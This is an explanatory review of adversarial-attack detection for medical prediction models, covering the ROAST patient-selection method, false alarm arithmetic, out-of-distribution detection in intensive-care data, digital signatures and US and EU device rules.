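Elnawawy and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ask which patients a detector should learn from, whereas most medical work on detection concerns what it should measure, such as pixels, internal features or SHAP values. In two studies, from 2025 and 2026, they argue that a detector trained on a few well-chosen patients can catch more attacks than one trained on all patients.

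### How false readings hide

Suppose a detector judges each glucose reading by its distance from the nearest reading in its training data, and an attacker reports a false reading of 210 mg/dL. If the training data come from a patient who stays between 80 and 130 mg/dL nearly all day, the nearest stored reading is 80 mg/dL away, so the false reading is easy to detect. If they come from a patient who spends a third of the day above 180, the nearest stored reading may be only 1 mg/dL away, and the detector accepts the same false reading as normal.

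If the builders pool both patients' data, the second patient's high readings also keep the detector from catching attacks on the first. This is the argument against training the detector on every patient, even though more data usually improves a model.

In their 2025 study, Elnawawy and colleagues trained one detector on all 12 patients in OhioT1DM, the diabetes dataset used for the glucose attack. It flagged a larger share of the false readings for patient A_5, whose glucose was mostly normal, than for patient A_2, who had the lowest ratio of normal to abnormal readings in the group. This comparison illustrates the problem, and the mechanism makes sense, but two patients are too few to test it.

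For the 2026 study, the researchers counted unusual values in three datasets. Besides OhioT1DM, they used MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston hospital database, and PhysioNet CinC, a collection of intensive-care records for predicting sepsis. One of their measures was the modified z-score:

$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \tilde{x})}{\text{MAD}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the median, and MAD is the median distance from it. A value counts as an outlier if its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. If the median glucose is 140 mg/dL and the MAD is 30, the upper limit is about 296 mg/dL.

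By this measure, outliers made up 12% of the average patient's data in OhioT1DM, 6% in MIMIC and 5% in PhysioNet CinC. The highest shares for a single patient were 19%, 23% and 37%, respectively. These shares depend heavily on the rule used, since the OhioT1DM average was only 3% under a second common rule. The five highest shares in MIMIC were identical to two decimal places, which may reflect how the database stores sparse records more than the patients' health.

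Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that these counts do not show that patients with more outliers are easier to attack. An outlier may also be a real symptom, and a detector trained without examples of real symptoms will tend to flag them.

### The five detectors

The k-nearest neighbours detector (kNN) stores its training data and scores a new input by its distance from the closest stored examples (seven in these studies). The score therefore depends only on nearby examples, with no assumption about the overall shape of the data.

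A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around the training data. In the version used for ROAST, the researchers' 2026 method, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma\,\|x-x_i\|^2\right) - \rho$$

and flags the input if the result is negative. Each training example $x_i$ with a positive weight $\alpha_i$ adds to the sum if the new input is close to it, and $\rho$ is the total needed to pass. A setting called $\nu$ limits the share of training data that may fall outside the boundary. The researchers set it to 0.5, so up to half may do so.

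MAD-GAN analyses glucose data in one-hour stretches of 12 consecutive time points. It consists of two LSTMs, which are networks that read data in time order. During training, one LSTM, the generator, produces artificial stretches of data while the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The anomaly score combines the discriminator's output for a new stretch with the generator's error in reproducing that stretch.

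In 2026 the researchers added two more detectors for some of the tests. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data into the smallest possible sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's centre. An LSTM autoencoder reconstructs a stretch of data and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

The 2025 study instead used kNN as an ordinary classifier, which gives a new input the most common label among its seven nearest neighbours. This classifier needs labelled examples of both benign and attacked data, so it was not strictly an anomaly detector.

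### From a simulated attack to a score

ROAST starts by attacking every patient's data with URET, the search tool from the glucose experiments. The targets are three published LSTM networks that forecast glucose, death and sepsis. The mortality network had an AUC of 87%, but the sepsis network scored only 0.278 on a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is no better than never predicting sepsis.

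ROAST then gives every moment in a patient's record an impact score:

$$R(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i \cdot Z_i(t)$$

$Z_i(t)$ is the squared difference between the true and false values of measurement $i$ at time $t$, and $S_i$ is a weight for that measurement. The researchers falsified only one measurement in each dataset, so the sum has one term. For glucose the weight is 10.78. If the attacker changes a reading from 110 to 150 mg/dL, the score is 10.78 × 40² = 17,248. A change from 110 to 190 gives 10.78 × 80² = 68,992. Doubling the change quadruples the score, because the researchers squared the difference to make large changes count disproportionately.

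In the 2025 version, $Z$ was instead the squared change in the network's *forecast*, and the weight depended on the resulting misdiagnosis. Mistaking low glucose for high had a weight of 64, since it could lead to an overdose, while mistaking normal glucose for low had a weight of 2. An attack that moved a forecast from 90 to 210 scored 32 × 120² = 460,800. One that moved a forecast from 65 to 185 scored twice as high, although the change was the same size. The researchers chose these weights themselves because they had no access to a specialist.

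In 2026, Elnawawy and colleagues took the weights from regression models fitted to patient data, which makes the weights less arbitrary. But when only one measurement is falsified, the weight multiplies every score in a dataset by the same number, so it can't change which patients resemble each other. It can still move patients between groups if the cut-off for separating the groups stays fixed. Elnawawy and colleagues found that the groups in OhioT1DM stayed stable when they changed the weight by up to 20%, or the cut-off by up to 10%.

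The change to $Z$ matters more. A score based on the false reading measures how far the attacker moved that reading, and the victim network affects it only through URET's search. The score also depends on the permitted range of false values. In the sepsis data, false heart rates had to lie between 120 and 140 beats per minute. A patient with a true rate of 70 needs a change of at least 50, which gives a score of at least 11,300, while a patient with a true rate of 115 may score as little as 113. So a very sick patient can look hard to attack because their heart rate was already close to the attacker's range. The 2025 score, which measured the effect on the forecast, was closer to what most people mean by vulnerability.

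### Grouping the patients

The scores over time form the patient's risk profile. To compare two profiles, ROAST uses dynamic time warping, which allows one of them to stretch so that similar events line up. Suppose the attack has a large effect on one patient after lunch and on another after dinner, giving profiles of 0, 9, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 9, 0. Compared point by point, they differ by 9 in two places, for a total of 18. Dynamic time warping matches the two peaks and the zeros around them, so the distance is 0. In its simplest form, it builds up the distance between profiles $a$ and $b$ like this:

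$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\big(D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\big)$$

The three options correspond to stretching one profile, stretching the other, or moving forward in both.

Hierarchical clustering then starts with each patient in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. ROAST measures the distance between groups by their two most different members, which keeps a patient with an extreme profile out of a group whose other members have mild ones. In each dataset, ROAST stopped at two groups because the largest gap was there, and labelled the group with the lower impact "less vulnerable".

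| Dataset | Falsified measurement | Permitted false values | Less vulnerable | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Glucose | 125–499 mg/dL fasting, 180–499 after a meal | 3 | 9 |
| MIMIC | Pacemaker rate | 150–200 per minute | 889 | 12,111 |
| PhysioNet CinC | Heart rate | 120–140 per minute | 11,299 | 29,037 |

ROAST trains the detector only on the less vulnerable group, which is 7% of patients in MIMIC. The researchers expect this group to give a more regular picture of benign data. That may be true, but the picture is unlikely to be typical of the other 93%.

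### What the added attacks do

A detector trained only on calm patients may learn too narrow a range of normal data and raise many false alarms. ROAST tries to prevent this with outlier exposure, adding known abnormal or attacked samples to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* describes training on example outliers as one of the most effective ways to improve detection of unfamiliar inputs.

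Outliers are usually labelled in the training data, and the model learns to treat them differently. ROAST instead mixes attacked samples from the less vulnerable patients into the benign data, one for each benign sample, and trains the detector without labels. Elnawawy and colleagues intend this to widen the region the detector accepts, though not as much as training on every patient would.

A toy kNN detector with one neighbour can flag both false and benign readings. Suppose it has stored four benign glucose readings of 90, 91, 93 and 97 mg/dL. Their distances from their nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the threshold is the median, 1.5. A new benign reading of 95 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, so the detector flags it. It also flags a false reading of 220, which is 123 away.

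Adding four false readings of 190, 210, 230 and 250, each 20 from its nearest neighbour, makes the median of all eight distances 12. The benign reading of 95 now passes, which removes a false alarm, but the false reading of 220 also passes because it is only 10 from a stored reading. A real detector uses more neighbours and several measurements, and the result depends on how the data are spread, but unlabelled attacks in the training data can hide new attacks as well as prevent false alarms. Any gain in recall must come mainly from leaving out the more vulnerable patients.

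The choice of added outliers also matters. *RODEO* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to create artificial outliers for image detectors. It requires these outliers to be diverse, and close to normal data yet different in meaning. Only one measurement changes in ROAST's attacked samples, so they are close to benign data in most respects but less diverse.

### The gains in recall

In 2025, on OhioT1DM alone, training on only the less vulnerable patients raised recall by 27.5% for kNN and 16.8% for the one-class SVM, compared with training on all 12 patients. These gains are relative, so a 16.8% gain would raise a recall of 50% to 58.4%. MAD-GAN flagged every attacked input with either training set. Precision fell by 5% for kNN, rose by 7.5% for the one-class SVM and hardly changed for MAD-GAN.

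Using three patients instead of 12 might have affected the results simply by making the training set smaller. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore also trained the detectors on three patients chosen at random, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. For kNN and the one-class SVM, the selected patients gave higher recall than this average. This is a sensible control, but there are 220 ways to choose three patients from 12, and some other trio might have done just as well even though the average was lower.

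A 2026 test compared ROAST with training a detector on benign data from all patients. Across three detectors and three datasets, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% under URET, a black-box attack, and 3.93% under FGSM, the one-step white-box attack.

The ROAST detectors in this comparison differed both in learning from fewer patients and in learning from attacked samples. Comparing them with the detectors trained on random or more vulnerable patients is a fairer test of whether selecting patients helps, because those detectors also learned from attacked samples.

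The average gain under URET also depends heavily on two of the nine results. For the one-class SVM, recall rose by 89.8% on MIMIC but only 3.13% on PhysioNet CinC. The MIMIC result contributes about 10 of the 16.2 points (89.8 ÷ 9), and the other eight results average about 7%. For kNN on OhioT1DM, recall rose by 27.8%, almost exactly as in 2025. Without that result as well, the remaining seven average about 4%, close to the gain under FGSM.

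### The pacemaker result

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so if it rose by 89.8%, the baseline one-class SVM must have flagged at most 53% of the attacked MIMIC records, about the share a coin toss would flag.

These attacks should have been easy to catch. URET replaced the pacemaker rate with a value between 150 and 200 per minute, while the highest rate recorded in the data was 130. A rule that flags any rate above 130 would catch them all with no false alarms on the recorded values, and it would not require a neural network or a selection of patients.

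The baseline may have failed because the one-class SVM combines all the measurements into a single distance. MIMIC records contain many vital signs, laboratory results and medications, so one extreme value may have little effect on the total. If so, ROAST partly corrected a weakness that a hospital could avoid by first checking that each measurement falls within a plausible range. The result does not show how much ROAST would help against a false heart rate of, say, 120, which such a check would miss.

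Glucose attacks are harder to catch with such a rule because people with diabetes often have readings above 180. The 27.8% gain for kNN on OhioT1DM is therefore more convincing evidence for the method than the much larger gain on MIMIC, although the OhioT1DM result comes from only 12 people.

### Other attacks

The 2026 study also includes PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Under PGD, recall was slightly lower with ROAST (0.62) than with the baseline (0.65). This matters because PGD is closer than FGSM to what a capable attacker would use.

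One might expect this if part of the benefit comes from familiarity with a particular attack. Watson and Al Moubayed saw a much larger drop when they tested their supervised detectors on an attack missing from the training data. ROAST relies on a simulated attack to choose the patients and then to produce the added samples. If a real attacker uses another method, the less vulnerable patients might be a different group.

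### Half the benign data above the threshold

A detector that flags every input has a recall of 100%, so MAD-GAN's perfect recall in 2025 is hard to interpret on its own. Such a detector would also have the same precision whichever patients it was trained on, and MAD-GAN's precision was similar for every training set. Its false positive rate would show whether it flagged every input.

ROAST sets the threshold at the median training score. The baseline's training data are all benign, so half of them score above the threshold, and about half of new benign data from similar patients should too. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so the baseline would raise roughly 144 false alarms a day for each patient, which is too many for home use. A more usual threshold, which flags 1% or 5% of benign data, would raise fewer false alarms but also lower recall.

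For detectors trained with added attacks, the median has a different meaning, because it ties recall to the false positive rate. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 benign and 1,000 attacked samples. A threshold at the median flags 1,000 of them. If 700 of these are attacked, the other 300 are benign, so recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 30%. The two rates always add up to 100% on the training data. Recall would be 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for a useless one.

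The baseline and ROAST operate at different false positive rates, so a difference in recall between them may come partly from the threshold. Comparing them by AUC, or by recall at a fixed false positive rate, would show whether selecting patients improves the detector's ranking of inputs or mainly shifts its alarm threshold.

### Reading the precision figures

Elnawawy and colleagues report that ROAST largely preserves precision and that only kNN lost any. Under URET, precision fell only for kNN on OhioT1DM, by about 5%. They attribute the loss to kNN's reliance on nearby examples, because leaving out patients removes the neighbours that made their readings look normal. Under FGSM, however, kNN's precision fell much further in one comparison, from 0.60 to 0.39, which raised the share of false alarms from two in five to about three in five.

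How bad this is depends on the share of attacked samples in the test data. The study reports the mix only for the training data, where it was one to one. A detector that flags inputs at random has a precision equal to the share of inputs that are attacked. If half of the test inputs were attacked, a precision of 0.39 would be worse than guessing, because the detector would have flagged benign inputs at about 1.6 times the rate of attacked ones. If one in ten was attacked, the same precision would be respectable, because the detector would have flagged attacked inputs at almost six times the rate of benign ones.

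The comparison between two detectors on the same test data is still valid, so kNN did become less precise. But the absolute figures do not apply to a hospital, where attacks would be far rarer than in any of these tests.

The researchers argue that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm because it can kill a patient, while a false alarm mainly takes up time and reduces availability. This is reasonable for a single reading, but less so if the detector withholds a large share of genuine readings, since an insulin system without usable readings can also harm the patient.

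### The patients left out

ROAST might protect the patients it learned from and neglect the others, who are the majority in all three datasets. To check this, the 2026 study calculated recall for each group separately. For the more vulnerable patients, whose data ROAST had left out of training, recall rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so the detector would miss 29 of every 100 attacks instead of 35. In 2025 the researchers had also tested the detectors on the more vulnerable patients alone and found detection rates similar to those for the less vulnerable ones.

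This addresses the concern about missed attacks well, because once the training data excludes the high readings of patients like A_2, a false high reading stands out for every patient, including A_2.

A_2's genuine high readings stand out for the same reason. A detector trained on people with mostly normal glucose has no data showing that 210 is ordinary for this patient. The added attacks may make it accept some high readings, but then it also accepts similar false ones. So the excluded patients may get both better protection from attacks and more false alarms, and recall measures only the protection. A hospital would want the false positive rate for each group before deciding whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

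Training a separate detector for each patient would avoid this conflict, because one patient's high readings could no longer hide an attack on another. A_2's detector would treat high readings as normal, but it would also miss many false ones, which was the original problem. Each detector would also need enough benign data from its patient, and a new patient has none. Elnawawy and colleagues study shared models because differences between patients affect these most.

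A patient who recovers may also move from one group to the other. The researchers note in the 2025 study that profiles built from older patients may not suit young ones. In 2026 they trained on roughly the first 80% of each record and tested on the rest, which allows for short-term changes but not for months of treatment. They recommend updating the profiles regularly.

### What the selection costs

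Training on fewer patients is much faster. On MIMIC, training time for the one-class SVM fell from 5.4 hours to 46 seconds, and the average reduction across the one-class SVM and MAD-GAN was 88.3%. These figures exclude the work of selecting the patients.

On OhioT1DM, simulating the attack took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12. Training MAD-GAN on only the selected patients then saved about 22 minutes per run. A hospital would have to train the detector 14 times to save any time overall, and more times if it repeated the simulation to update the patients' profiles. The larger datasets recover the time sooner, because simulation takes only a second or two per patient, but speed is a minor benefit for a detector that needs retraining only occasionally.

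### An attacker who ignores the detector

Elnawawy and colleagues state that they assumed, for all of these results, that the attacker does not know about the detector, so the tests do not measure how ROAST would perform against the adaptive attacks that defeated many other detectors.

ROAST might even help such an attacker. The added attacks enter the training data without labels, so a detector like kNN may treat the area around them as normal. An attacker who ran the same public tool on similar patients could learn roughly where those samples lie and choose false readings close to them, like the reading of 220 in the toy example. It is an open question whether this would work on the real detectors, but it would be a natural first attack to try.

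## False alarms, unusual patients and the rules for medical devices

Nearly all the readings a detector screens are benign, so whether patients and staff can tolerate it depends largely on how often it flags benign readings. At 288 glucose readings a day, a detector that flags 5% of benign readings gives the patient about 14 false alarms a day, around five of them during an eight-hour night.

If attackers alter a share $p$ of all readings, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

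$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose an attacker alters one reading in 10,000 and recall is 90%. Out of a million readings, 100 are false and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 benign readings, so only 0.18% of its alarms are real, or one in 556. A patient needs about 35 days to produce 10,000 readings, and would sit through 500 false alarms in that time for one attacked reading. A stricter threshold changes the figures as follows:

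| False positive rate | False alarms per patient | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 a day | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 a day | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 a week | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 every 5 weeks | 47% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume recall stays at 90%, whereas in practice recall falls as the threshold rises. Very low false positive rates are also hard to confirm. The 12 people in OhioT1DM have roughly 30,000 test readings in total, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% should raise about three false alarms on the whole test set, which is too few to distinguish it from one with twice that rate.

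A device could wait for three flagged readings in a row before sounding an alarm. If false alarms were independent, this would cut a 5% rate to 0.0125%, or about one a month. But a large meal can keep glucose unusual for an hour or more, so a detector that flags one benign reading will probably flag the next. Waiting also delays the alarm by ten minutes, and a false forecast can trigger a dose sooner.

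Levy and colleagues set the MGM detector to flag 5% of clean images. At that rate, it would reject ten clean scans a day in a department that takes 200.

### What hospitals know about false alarms

Hospitals have long dealt with alarms that are mostly false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. Audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

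Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against all the available ECG and blood pressure traces, and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

So the rhythm alarms had a precision of about 11%, about 60 times that of the glucose detector with a 5% false positive rate, but they still caused trouble. Staff who hear too many false alarms stop noticing them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 at a prestigious US medical centre after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

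Other papers give similar figures, often from older studies. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false and that some nurses ignore alarms or turn them off inappropriately. According to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms.

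It is much less clear how much harm each extra alarm does. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is little evidence on exactly how the number of alarms relates to alarm fatigue, and that researchers disagree on how to measure the fatigue. In early 2024, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A survey of that size could easily miss a moderate difference, and days worked are a crude measure of alarms heard. A hospital therefore cannot calculate how much ten more alarms a day would harm its patients, but it has good reason to expect some harm.

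### Benign inputs that look abnormal

In practice, false alarms fall mostly on patients who differ from the training data, although the alarm arithmetic spreads them evenly across all patients. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution and have built many detectors for it, mainly to warn doctors when a prediction may be unreliable. These detectors often use the same methods as attack detectors, but a hospital that wants to catch attackers has to count every genuine patient flagged by them as a false alarm.

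Rare diseases are one cause of false alarms. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, warn that if the training data contain too few patients with some condition, a detector may flag new patients with that condition even though they belong in the population. The overall false positive rate can look ordinary even when the detector flags most of these patients. For example, if 2% of patients have a rare disease and the detector flags 60% of them and 4% of everyone else, the overall rate is 5.1%.

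Fitting a separate model of normal data to each condition would not solve the problem. As Zadorozhny and colleagues point out, the system would have to predict the patient's condition before it could choose a model. During an attack, the attacker has already changed that prediction.

Equipment and medical practice change too. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, cite an experiment in which researchers used advanced image processing to make scans from different sources look alike. Machine learning models could still easily identify each scan's source, so such processing may not stop a detector from reacting to a new scanner.

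An anomaly detector that checks only X-rays cannot detect a change in how doctors interpret them. If doctors revise which signs count as disease, the correct answers change but the X-rays do not, so the detector raises no new alarms even though the network's diagnoses are out of date. Its anomaly scores may rise when the inputs themselves change, for example because the average patient gets older or an epidemic makes one disease more common.

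### Tests on intensive-care records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether a network's uncertainty could be used to detect patients unlike those it was trained on. Their networks predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from MIMIC-III and from eICU, a database that covers many US hospitals. They turned 14 clinical variables into 588 numbers per patient, such as each variable's average and maximum over different periods.

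In one test, researchers multiplied a single number in a record by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Uncertainty should have risen with the size of the error, but for most of the networks it fell, and was lower for corrupted records than for genuine ones. A linear risk score shows how this can happen. If a measurement with a weight of 0.1 goes from 1 to 1,000, it adds about 100 to the score, and the predicted risk becomes practically 100%, which counts as very low uncertainty.

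In another test, Ulmer and colleagues left a group of patients out of training and checked whether the models flagged its members as unfamiliar. The groups included women, black patients, newborns, emergency admissions and people with epilepsy. The models clearly distinguished only newborns from the patients they were trained on. They did little better than guessing on emergency admissions, although 59% of the 588 numbers describing each patient differed significantly between that group and the rest.

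A difference between two groups can be statistically significant but too small to show which group an individual patient belongs to. Suppose a measurement is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher in one group. With 10,000 patients in each group, a statistical test will give very strong evidence of the difference. Yet if the values in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a random patient from the higher group exceeds a random patient from the other only 58% of the time. The groups overlap so much that no detector using only this measurement can separate them well.

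Missing the emergency admissions would have mattered because most of the networks predicted deaths in that group with an AUC of only 71% to 75%, compared with about 85% for ordinary test patients. Some of the drop may come from the test's design, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the data and removing them left few patients to train on.

Zadorozhny and colleagues had more success with detectors that model the data directly. They used records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam and counted patients on their last day before discharge as "normal". Their best detector was a normalising flow, which learns a reversible transformation from patient data to a bell curve and flags records that are improbable under that curve. It almost perfectly recognised patients who were still four or five days from discharge. It also separated patients with COVID-19 from normal ones with an AUC above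 90%, while three other detectors scored above 70%.

This is a good result for a warning system, since a model built before the pandemic might not work on a new disease. But it would have been a serious problem for an attack detector, which in early 2020 would have flagged many COVID-19 patients as possible attacks when intensive care staff had no time to investigate.

The broadest comparison is *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), which tested 24 methods on eICU and MIMIC-IV. In the easier tests, the detectors learned from one database and had to flag patients from the other as unfamiliar. In the harder tests, they learned from one group of patients within a database and had to flag everyone else in it. The table shows the AUC for some of the methods, and its last row gives the autoencoder's false positive rate when it caught 95% of the unfamiliar patients.

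| | eICU, other database | MIMIC-IV, other database | MIMIC-IV, other care units | eICU, other ethnic groups | eICU, patients aged 70 or under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5% | 99.8% | 79.4% | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| Normalising flow | 100% | 87.4% | 31.8% | 61.1% | 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.9% | 99.7% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 51.6% |
| Network's own confidence | 63.6% | 19.5% | 65.0% | 51.3% | 47.1% |
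| Autoencoder, false positive rate | 17.5% | 0.2% | 72.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting very different patients is almost a solved problem, while detecting slightly different ones is not. The normalising flow, which was best in Amsterdam, was perfect in one of these tests and worse than guessing in another. A hospital therefore cannot choose a detector based on results from elsewhere. A detector with a respectable AUC can also raise many false alarms. The autoencoder, with an AUC of 79.4%, had to flag 73% of normal patients to catch 95% of those from other care units.

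The researchers also repeated the test with corrupted numbers. When they multiplied one number by ten, the best method reached an AUC of 84.4% on eICU and 78.4% on MIMIC-IV. That error would turn a heart rate of 80 into 800, which a one-line rule could reject. No method exceeded 92% even when they multiplied by 1,000. This may be partly because multiplication barely changes numbers at or near zero.

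Results on images follow the same pattern. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested popular detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The detectors worked well on some kinds of unfamiliar image but failed on those that closely resembled the training data, which is the kind of image evasion attacks are designed to produce.

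A network can be safe to use on patients unlike those it was trained on. Ulmer and colleagues found almost no overlap between the patients in two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. Yet when they trained networks on one database and applied them to the other, most still predicted deaths with an AUC of about 87%. A detector that blocked every patient from the other database would have withheld good predictions, while letting through the emergency admissions on whom the networks did badly.

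### What can follow a flag

An alarm is only useful if someone can act on it. The simplest response is to measure again. This works well for accidental errors, because a loose sensor or a patient who moved will probably give a normal result the second time. It does not distinguish a rare disease from an attack, because an unusual patient will look unusual again and an attacker who still controls the connection can falsify the second reading too. An independent measurement is more informative. For example, a finger-prick test does not use the glucose sensor, so a large disagreement between the two suggests a fault or an attack, while agreement suggests that the patient really has unusual glucose.

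The system can also refer an unusual record to a clinician. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using SHAP values to show which measurements made the record unusual, so that staff do not have to search through hundreds of numbers. If the flagged measurement is potassium, for example, a doctor can check it quickly. Explanations take computing time, however, and two of the detectors in their study produced scores and explanations almost 30 times faster than the rest.

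If neither is possible, the system can fall back on a simpler rule. An insulin pump might return to the patient's usual background dose, as stopping insulin is not always safe. A hospital might use a risk score with only a few inputs. The rule must not depend on the suspect reading, because a simple formula would also give a wrong result if the glucose level were false.

The fallback also lets an attacker disrupt treatment without fooling the victim model, because a stream of strange readings will make the detector shut the model out. Patients with rare conditions may routinely get the fallback, even if the network would have served them well.

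### Protecting the data instead

Anomaly detectors try to infer from an input's content whether someone has changed it. A digital signature checks this directly, and Levy and colleagues recommend it for medical scans. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the image file, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes by one grey level.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. The result is the signature.
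3. Before analysing the image, the diagnostic software decrypts the signature with the matching public key and computes the hash of the image it received.
4. If the two hashes differ, someone or something has altered the file.

Even the smallest change to an image breaks its signature, so the perturbation budget doesn't matter to this check. The check also ignores what the image shows, so a rare disease or a new scanner with its own key causes no false alarms. Ordinary software can cause false alarms, because resizing or compressing an image also changes the file. Each program that does this therefore has to check the old signature and add its own.

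DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. Levy and colleagues stress that hospitals must also verify the signatures at the receiving end.

Other protections stop different attacks:

| Protection | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the file | Accidental damage | An attacker who alters the file and recomputes the hash |
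| Signature made at the device | Any change after signing | Changes before signing, stolen keys, old recordings sent again |
| Encrypted connection with a tampering check | Reading or altering data on the way | Malware on the device at either end |
| Range check | Impossible values | False values that a real patient could have |
| Anomaly detector | Some unusual patterns, wherever they arise | Attacks that resemble normal data |

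The main weakness of signing is that it can't detect tampering that happens before the image is signed. If someone sticks a printed patch beside a mole, the camera photographs the patch and signs the picture, and the signature is valid. Finlayson and colleagues tested only digital patches, but a printed one could work in the same way. A dishonest doctor who operates the camera is harder to guard against than a hacker on the network, because the doctor can interfere before the picture is taken.

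Replaying an old recording is easier to prevent. The recording still has a valid signature, so the signature should also cover the time and the patient's identity, and the receiving software has to check both.

Signing a glucose sensor's readings would protect them on the way to the phone, which is where Elnawawy and colleagues assume the attack happens. It would not help if the attacker had taken over the sensor itself, or if malware altered the readings after the phone had verified them.

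Levy and colleagues go further and argue that hospitals can guarantee the integrity of their images, partly because imaging networks are closed systems. There is reason to doubt this, because they also list ways into those networks through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi and physical access to equipment, and cite more than 500 healthcare organisations that reported breaches in 2019. Signatures are still a much stronger defence than any published detector against someone who alters stored images, provided the keys stay secret.

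Range checks are simple and can catch crude attacks, such as the false pacemaker rates in the ROAST experiments. They work best when the limits mark what is physically possible. Bedside monitors use narrower limits because they are meant to find patients in trouble. In the San Francisco units, the monitors by default sounded an alarm for any heart rate below 50 or above 130, and alarms of this general type went off more than 600,000 times in a month. A hospital that used such limits to detect tampering would also get too many alarms.

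### What the rules require

Since 2023, US law has required companies that want to sell internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends controls such as authentication, encryption and data integrity checks, which mostly protect the path to the model. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers the model itself and lists evasion as a threat. Both draft and final guidance contain only recommendations, and a company may meet the underlying legal requirements in another way.

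Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It mentions adversarial examples by name and requires companies, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. As of October 2026, these duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

The article does not prescribe a method, a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. Companies can therefore use signatures and adversarial training as well as detectors, which is sensible because attackers can reach a scan and a glucose reading in different ways. But a company could also cite a detector tested only against FGSM to show compliance, unless the assessor asks how the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it.

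The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made alarm safety a national patient safety goal in 2014. A detector with a high false positive rate might help a manufacturer show that it has considered evasion attacks, but it could also make the hospital's alarms harder to control.

### Whether anyone has been attacked

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented evasion attack on a clinical prediction network in routine use. The published attacks are experiments on stored data or laboratory equipment, such as the glucose sensor test by Bird and colleagues.

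Breaches of hospital systems, by contrast, are common. The 2019 breaches that Levy and colleagues cite affected 23.5 million people. But that figure concerns exposed data, and a thief who copies a scan has no reason to alter it. Criminals also have easier ways to make money than altering scans, such as ransom demands and false billing codes.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. An altered image looks normal, and a hospital that later found a wrong diagnosis would probably blame the model or the doctor. Without signatures or stored originals, investigators would have little to compare the image with.

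Still, the lack of cases affects how useful a detector is. The rate of one attacked reading in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate may be far lower. If it were one in 10 million, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise more than half a million false alarms for every attack it caught.
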